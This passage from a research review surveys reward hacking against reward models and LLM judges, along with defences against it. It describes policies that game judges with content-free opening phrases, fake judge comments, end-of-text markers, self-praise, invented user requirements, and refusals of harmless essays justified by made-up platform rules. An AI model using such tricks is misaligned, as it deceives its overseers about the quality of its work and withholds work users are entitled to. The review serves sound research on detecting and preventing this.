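With GPT-4 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, InfoRM without the distance penalty won 58.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts against a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. Against the average of an ensemble, it won 49.2% and lost 15.3%. On harmlessness prompts, a standard reward model with an ordinary KL penalty did slightly better than InfoRM for two of the four policies tested, and for Qwen2.5, InfoRM did better only with the distance penalty. The approach is also limited in principle,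 because if the human labellers favoured long answers, length does predict their preferences and training will tend to keep it in the code.

Fein and colleagues edit a trained reward model. They subtract the average hidden state of short correct answers from that of long ones, then remove the resulting direction from every hidden state before it reaches the score layer. This reduced length and uncertainty biases without noticeably harming accuracy on RewardBench 2, but sycophancy and a preference for particular models' styles did not correspond to a single direction. When Lamparth and colleagues tested the method with best-of-n sampling, it improved results for four of five reward models.

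### Faults of the format and faults of learning

True quality can rise and then fall even without a scalar reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The formula fitted well, and correcting for length did not remove the decline. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so any model that learns from their choices can acquire the same bias.

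The lack of an explanation is a fault of the scalar format itself, and the lack of a ceiling probably is too. A Bradley–Terry score has no maximum, so a policy can keep raising its score by exaggerating a feature that a judge's rating would stop rewarding at 10. *ODIN* tested capping the score as a remedy. A well-chosen cap improved the policies but took careful tuning to find, and a cap set too low hid the differences among good answers.

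## How do policies exploit generative judges?

A generative judge reads the answer as part of a longer text that also contains the judge's instructions, the prompt and sometimes a reference answer. It generates its verdict as a continuation of that text, so an answer can influence the verdict without being good. For example, the answer can contain a statement that it is correct, an imitation of the judge's remarks, or only the opening of a solution.

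### Answers with nothing in them

A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues to discover one way that policies exploit generative judges (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their policy answered reasoning questions, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases that would normally introduce a solution. The judge kept accepting these phrases even though it had the reference solution.

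Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten responses that answer nothing, on five sets of questions. Some were introductory phrases in various languages, and others were single punctuation marks or a blank. A judge was therefore wrong whenever it accepted one.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
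| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, trained as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones vary in how easily they are fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of mathematics problems. None of the patterns tested fooled Qwen3.8-27B on more than 1.5% of problems.

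Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal that a judge accepts empty answers. On real answers, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people more closely than the 7-billion-parameter one did, yet it accepted empty answers five times as often. Letting the judges reason doesn't reliably fix this. When Zhao and colleagues did so and took a majority vote over five runs, the average acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one.

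Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better. On school mathematics, the larger judge's acceptance of empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that is given the question may solve the problem itself, match its own solution to the reference, and accept the policy's answer without checking it. On a set of open-domain questions, however, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often cannot assess such answers without the question.

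The last two rows of the table show the effect of training. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labelled answers from earlier work and added 20,000 containing only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong. None of the additions matched the ten test answers, so the judge must have learned something more general than a list of bad answers. Its agreement with people stayed about the same. Most of the improvement, however, came from the original 160,000, which had already cut acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases at the end of an answer, such as ones suggesting that the writer has checked the result, can fool judges in the same way.

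### Which flaw will a policy find?

A judge may accept many kinds of empty answer, but a policy can learn only from those it happens to write. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the exposure of a pattern as

exposure = p · a

where p is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern before training and a is the share of such answers that the judge accepts. Multiplying by the number of answers per training step, 256 in their experiments, gives the rewards the pattern can expect to collect at each step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time would collect 2.3. One that appears in 3% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time would collect 4.6, so the policy should exploit it first even though the judge resists it better.

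To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on mathematics problems against seven judges. They studied 14 patterns, including meaningless characters, bare claims of correctness, fake system messages and instructions addressed to the judge. The policy produced these patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Before the main training, they therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on the run.

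In 12 of 36 runs, the policy began to exploit at least one pattern. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy had written most often in only 2. In six further runs with two planted patterns, the policy again always exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first, and exposure roughly predicted when it would begin.

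The results also show why accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge can be exploited. A judge fine-tuned as a verifier correctly graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted the planted patterns far more often.

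Every exploit took hold on hard problems, which follows from how GRPO computes advantages. If a share q of the eight answers in a group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

An accepted answer's advantage is about 2.47 when the judge accepts one answer in eight, and about 0.35 when it accepts seven in eight. (Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives values about 6% smaller than the population version used earlier.) On a hard problem, the policy's real attempts mostly fail, so an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one rewarded. On an easy problem, several correct answers are rewarded too. If the judge accepts the pattern less often than it accepts the policy's other answers, the pattern's average advantage is negative and training discourages it.

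In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used a hard or an easy problem set, an exploit pattern became established in 7 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The two sets also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, developers face a tradeoff, because a policy trained with GRPO learns very little from prompts on which nearly every answer succeeds, while the harder prompts it learns more from also reward exploits more strongly.

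Auditing the judge and the policy before training lets a developer fix the most exposed flaw, but this may not delay exploitation for long. In two repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Exposure predicted the new exploit in one of the two. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy's first exploit stayed the same, as exposure had predicted. Exposure is also of little use for predicting what happens after the first exploit. Once that pattern fills most of each group, another pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it even more often, and in several runs such a pattern took over.

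The method covers only patterns that someone has thought to list, and the experiments needed planted examples to produce any exploitation within 300 steps. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed shows that exploitation can occur without planted examples.

### Wrong answers that look right

A policy can also fool a judge with a wrong solution that looks ordinary. The risk is greatest when the judge has no reference answer and must decide from the text alone.

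Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this exploitation with 12 pairs of policies and judges on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. The reward was based on the judge's probability of answering yes. In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution.

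The table shows the results for the smaller policy after 150 training steps. AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Depth measures how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers moved from its initial value towards 100%.

| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
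| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings. Scalar reward models typically improve a policy before they harm it, but these judges produced almost no initial improvement.

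The training recipe could have caused that, so Wang repeated it with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054, which suggests that the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so its lack of progress may have had another cause. The difference between 0.04 and 0.054 is small, though, and the falls in accuracy under the weaker judges are better evidence of harm.

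A developer could easily have missed the problem because, in 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose at first. Wang examined four of these pairings and found that the policy was mostly giving its most probable answer more often, and that answer was no more likely to be correct than before.

Across the 12 pairings, judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69), though the 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge did better, but size alone explains little, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon hacking begins. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts that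 idea, but 12 pairings are too few to settle the question.

All these judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, and the policies were tiny by current standards. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern in somewhat larger models that judged their own answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers to GSM8K problems, judged them without a reference answer, and was trained with DPO on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

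Accuracy was this low because Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning. That choice matters, since

share accepted − share correct = (1 − c)·f − c·m

where c is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − c, because a policy can only fool the judge with answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. A policy that already solves most of its training problems therefore has little to exploit. But the gap does not depend on suppressing the reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned normally about recent programming problems solved 30% of them, and when it judged its own programs the gap was 0.28 before any training.

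Adding more judges helped very little. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, up from 44% before training. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the policy learned to produce answers that passed all three judges, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. As with ensembles of scalar models, requiring judges to agree gives no protection against errors they share. Wang found less overlap between judges' errors. A Llama judge rarely accepted wrong answers that had passed the weakest Qwen judge, but it sometimes accepted those that had passed the stronger Qwen judges.

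### Making the judge answer first

Changing the order of the judge's steps did help. When Zhou told the judge to recalculate the solution before giving its verdict, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2% of them, although it could see the policy's answer in both cases.

A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. The actual acceptance rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge's supposed recalculation must have depended on the answer it was meant to check.

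For the training reward, Zhou then used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

The defence only works if the judge can solve the problems itself. Zhou tested it on programming tasks, using each judge to pick the best of 16 programs. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't yet apply to creative writing such as a bear story. A judge limited to problems it can solve is also of little use for supervising a policy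 that has become better than the judge.

### Persuading a judge that reasons

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge reasoned about each solution without a reference answer, and the reward was the share of eight votes that favoured the policy.

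The policy learned to write authoritatively, to claim that problems were flawed, and to insert comments that looked like the judge's own. About 90% of its answers contained these fake comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so reasoning did not protect the judge for long. Wang cites another experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges also did well with the gold evaluator, partly by writing adversarial answers.

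Kenton and colleagues' defence is to train a critic alongside the policy, using the same model for both roles. The model writes a solution, then in a separate turn argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both before voting. If the solution earns a reward of 0.75, the critic earns 0.25. With the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as it was at the start for much longer. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward.

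With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, while without it accuracy fell. This stability matters more than the two-point gain. Developers cannot tell when to stop training on tasks that have no answer key, so a method that keeps accuracy stable is more useful for those tasks than one with a slightly higher peak.

But the critic also learns to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the policy of misreading the problem. Letting the policy reply to the critique made this weak judge more reliable, though the replies were full of capital letters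 and accusations. The method takes more training steps, and the evidence comes only from mathematics, where a false claim is easier to expose than in an essay.

In the same experiments, pairwise judging, in which the judge picks the better of two solutions, led to faster hacking than showing the judge one solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This is evidence against pairwise judging for problems with right answers, though it is little guide to judging research reports or stories.

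### Exploiting a rubric

A written rubric makes a judge harder to sway with appealing style, because the judge must look for specific things in the answer. The policy can still learn what the judge will accept as meeting the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training.

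One study trained policies with a weak judge and with a strong judge, and used a three-member panel to check the judges' grading. At each checkpoint, the study measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

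Both judges made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it only touched on the right topic. If a rubric for the bear story required the bear to befriend the seal and return home, either judge might accept a story in which the bear befriends the seal but never leaves the beach. Splitting compound criteria would probably remove some of these errors, but not those that come from loose reading.

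A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After training with the strong judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but the same kind of models without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded the presence of some item, so a longer answer with more claims had more chances to score, and few criteria penalised false or pointless additions.

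To detect the first problem without a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks while the policy is really learning what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. Developers can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it depends on the same rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal what the rubric omits.

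*Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a similar measurement with a single stronger judge. Its overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. The paper also tracks the full training reward, because a supposed defence may reduce hacking merely by slowing learning.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases that bless the reader, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3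 policy with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, for eight runs in total.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, but at very different times. It began adding blessings to health answers at about step 68, while self-praise took until about step 460 on health questions and 478 on instructions. Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training spread sooner, since training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, whose low rubric scores initially worked against it. Like exposure, the timing depends on the policy's tendencies as well as the judge's.

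Policies usually exploited the bias quickly once they had found it. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. Even when instructed to use this layout, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking also reduced the policies' abilities. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, some of the hacked policies scored at least as well as the policy trained without a bonus, perhaps because the language model that grades that benchmark gives higher scores for the same features.

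As a defence, Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it began. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It found hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had a single, clear-cut bias, so a real judge with several weaker biases would be a harder test. The agent also only reports the problem, and developers must still repair the reward.

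### Gradient regularisation

A different type of defence changes how the policy learns instead of what the judge sees. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the answer would lose most of it. An odd piece of formatting that confuses a judge is an example. A good answer should still be good after a slight change. They therefore train the policy to maximise

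J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers the policy away from regions where the reward changes steeply. To estimate its effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the added cost was small.

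The test of the method on GSM8K used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Policies trained without any penalty fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows how many test problems each policy solved.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
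| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact answer check, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Unlike a KL penalty, the gradient penalty lets the policy move far from its starting point as long as the reward stays smooth, which may explain the better results. With scalar reward models, it also did better than a KL penalty, so its advantage isn't specific to judges. The last row shows that accuracy still fell well short when a judge supplied the reward.

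The size of the gradient may also warn of hacking, because it rose when hacking began in the unpenalised run. But the mathematical argument assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true rewards. This is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can spoil a solution. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that an exploit could sit on a broad plateau of reward instead of a sharp peak, in which case the penalty might even favour it. They saw no such case, but fluent wrong solutions could be one. A judge that misses an arithmetic slip will probably miss it in many wordings, so its reward would stay high when the answer changes slightly.

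## Which format has trained better policies in direct comparisons?

Two experiments from 2026 trained policies with answer-only judges and with reasoning judges, with seemingly contradictory results. In the March experiment, answer-only judges led to severe reward hacking, while reasoning judges produced policies with very high gold scores. In the October experiment, answer-only judges usually produced the policies that the gold evaluator rated highest. Both results depend heavily on the choice of gold evaluator, and neither experiment included a scalar reward model. Direct comparisons between scalar models and judges are smaller, and most change several things at once.

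### A gold evaluator that reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used generative judges throughout. Their gold evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned at length about an answer before giving it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Its judgements of answers to general instructions provided about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The researchers then used these smaller models as judges to train policies, and had the gold evaluator score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

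The answer-only judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned only the scores. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion parameters and began with distillation, learning to write the gold evaluator's reasoning as well as its score. They then trained with GRPO, using the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold score and ŝ the judge's score. An output without a valid score earned −1. This second stage mostly fixed formatting errors, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%, so the reasoning judges probably learned most of what they knew about quality from distillation.

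The policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty. The reward was the judge's expected score, as in direct RLAIF. A full run took about 120 hours. Runs with a reasoning judge used 64 GPUs, half of them for the judge.

Every policy trained with an answer-only judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the hacking.

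With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had discovered something.

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. In one case, the user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the made-up rule, judged the refusal correct, and gave the answer a 9, even though its instructions already told it to look for answers crafted to win a high score and rate them as very poor.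 The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

The high gold scores are therefore no evidence that reasoning judges trained better policies. A model that refuses to write a harmless essay is less useful than the Llama model the training started from. The falling gold scores under the answer-only judges may even be a sign that the gold evaluator worked well, because it did not reward whatever the smaller judges had wrongly scored highly.

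### What the successful judges had in common

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high gold scores. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Perfect agreement is 100.

| Judge | Parameters | Agreement with gold evaluator | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
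| Answer-only, with rubrics | 14B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 4B | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| Reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 8B | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| Reasoning, GRPO only | 4B | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, GRPO only | 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, medium effort | 8B | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| Reasoning, low effort | 8B | 79.9 | Worse reward hacking than medium effort |

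The highest agreement came from an answer-only judge that read a rubric the gold evaluator had written for each prompt, but this judge still led to reward hacking. A reasoning judge less than a third of its size led to high gold scores, even though its agreement was nearly four points lower. Three reasoning judges had agreement of about 86 but produced three different results, so agreement on fixed answers was almost useless for predicting how training would turn out.

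Distillation mattered more. Reasoning judges trained only on the gold scores, without distillation, led to the same kind of hacking as answer-only judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no judge training brought only limited gains, even though it reasoned before scoring.

Judges trained on shorter reasoning also led to worse results. The researchers had the gold evaluator reason less, kept only the cases where it reached the same score as before, and distilled new judges from them. These judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort and 200 at medium effort, compared with 982 at high effort. Because the retained scores were unchanged, the worse results must come mainly from the shorter reasoning, though the low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples.

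Distillation plausibly copied the gold evaluator's weaknesses along with its skill. If a made-up rule derails the gold evaluator's reasoning, it will probably also derail a judge trained to reason in the same way. A policy that learns to use such a rule during training then scores highly with both. An answer-only judge has different weaknesses, and exploiting them doesn't raise a policy's score with the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, that supervising a judge's reasoning can be more valuable than supervising only its verdicts. The results fit both readings because the policies learned to exploit every measure of quality in the experiment.

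The results with the smallest judges may reflect a real benefit of reasoning. At 1.7 billion parameters, policies trained with the reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with the answer-only judge, and their scores then declined less. Their gold scores never rose sharply as they did with the larger reasoning judges, so these policies may not have learned to game the gold score.

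### Pairwise judging and the public benchmark

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairwise judges of 8 billion parameters. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the others in its group. Training took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, so they ran this version only with the Llama policy.

The reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 94.8% of test pairs, compared with 90.0% for the answer-only judge. As before, policies trained with the reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold evaluator, while those trained with the answer-only judge showed severe reward hacking.

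The tricks also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The scores below are win rates, corrected for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
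| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The policy trained with the pairwise judge practically matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025, and easily beat GPT-4.1, the judge. Without the correction for style, it won 99.2% of the comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% of those on hard prompts. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise, and extra requirements presented as part of the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real, and only the policy's answer met them.

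This trick suits a pairwise judge because an invented requirement lowers the judge's view of the competitor and raises its view of the policy. The policies based on the two Qwen models did not reach comparable benchmark scores, so success also depended on which tricks a policy happened to learn.

### A gold evaluator that answers at once

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* studied short stories instead of general instructions. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that picked the better of two stories without reasoning. The researchers trained it on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label other pairs of human-written stories, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They trained the answer-only judges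 to output the gold label. They trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, rewarding them for reaching the gold label and providing no example reasoning.

The policies were also Qwen3 models, trained with online DPO. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the update skipped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The gold evaluator then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

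At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the answer-only judges did. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
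| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the interval lies entirely above zero. The intervals account only for random variation in which comparisons the gold evaluator made, not for variation between training runs. Each setting had only one run per format.

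Individual ratings were also noisy. In a separate comparison of trained and untrained reasoning judges, one policy's rating rose by 128 points between steps 450 and 460 while another's fell by 76. A peak is the highest of about 47 such ratings, so it is partly luck. Averaging the five best ratings in each run reduces the effect of luck, and the policies trained with answer-only judges still led in the same seven settings, by an average of 107 points.

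Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more points after their peak, an average of 130 by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating fell by 301 points between steps 320 and 460 while the judge's own rating of the policy rose by 163. With a judge of this size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, while the smallest policies peaked only near the end of training. This fits NVIDIA's experience with larger policies.

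Training the judge for longer did not always produce a better policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, which agreed with 79.2% of the gold labels, trained a better policy than the one from step 300, which agreed with 82.3%. The difference could be chance, since they trained only one policy with each version, but it matches Liu and colleagues' finding that higher agreement does not guarantee a better result.

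### How much of the lead is real?

When the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the answer-only judge of the same size reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Its stories also repeated lines more often than those from the policy trained with the reasoning judge. The gold evaluator compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect that nearly all of them started alike, though a reader of many stories would quickly notice.

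A second evaluator, the much larger Qwen3-235B, did not confirm the lead. It compared the peak stories from the two formats on 40 prompts in each of two settings and chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%).

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* calls this result inconclusive, which is fair for the choice between formats, but the result is more informative about the gold evaluator. The Elo leads in the table imply that the answer-only side should win about 68% of comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with the 14-billion-parameter ones. It won 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%), and both implied rates lie outside the 95% intervals for these results. Most of the lead seems to reflect preferences of the gold evaluator that the second evaluator did not share. The second evaluator also gave its verdicts without reasoning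 and came from the same model family, so an outside evaluator might have agreed even less.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Neither study tested why its result differs from the other's, so the explanations below are inferences.

The two experiments used different kinds of reasoning judge. In the October study, all the reasoning judges used to train policies had learned from verdicts alone, and Liu and colleagues found that such judges led to reward hacking. The studies agree on this point, and Lai and colleagues' finding that judges trained on verdicts often reach them for the wrong reasons is consistent with it. The October study also tried distillation from an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, but the resulting 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with only 64.7% of the gold labels, compared with 83.2% after GRPO. The distillation that worked for Liu and colleagues trained judges to copy the gold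 evaluator's own reasoning, which is impossible when that evaluator gives only answers.

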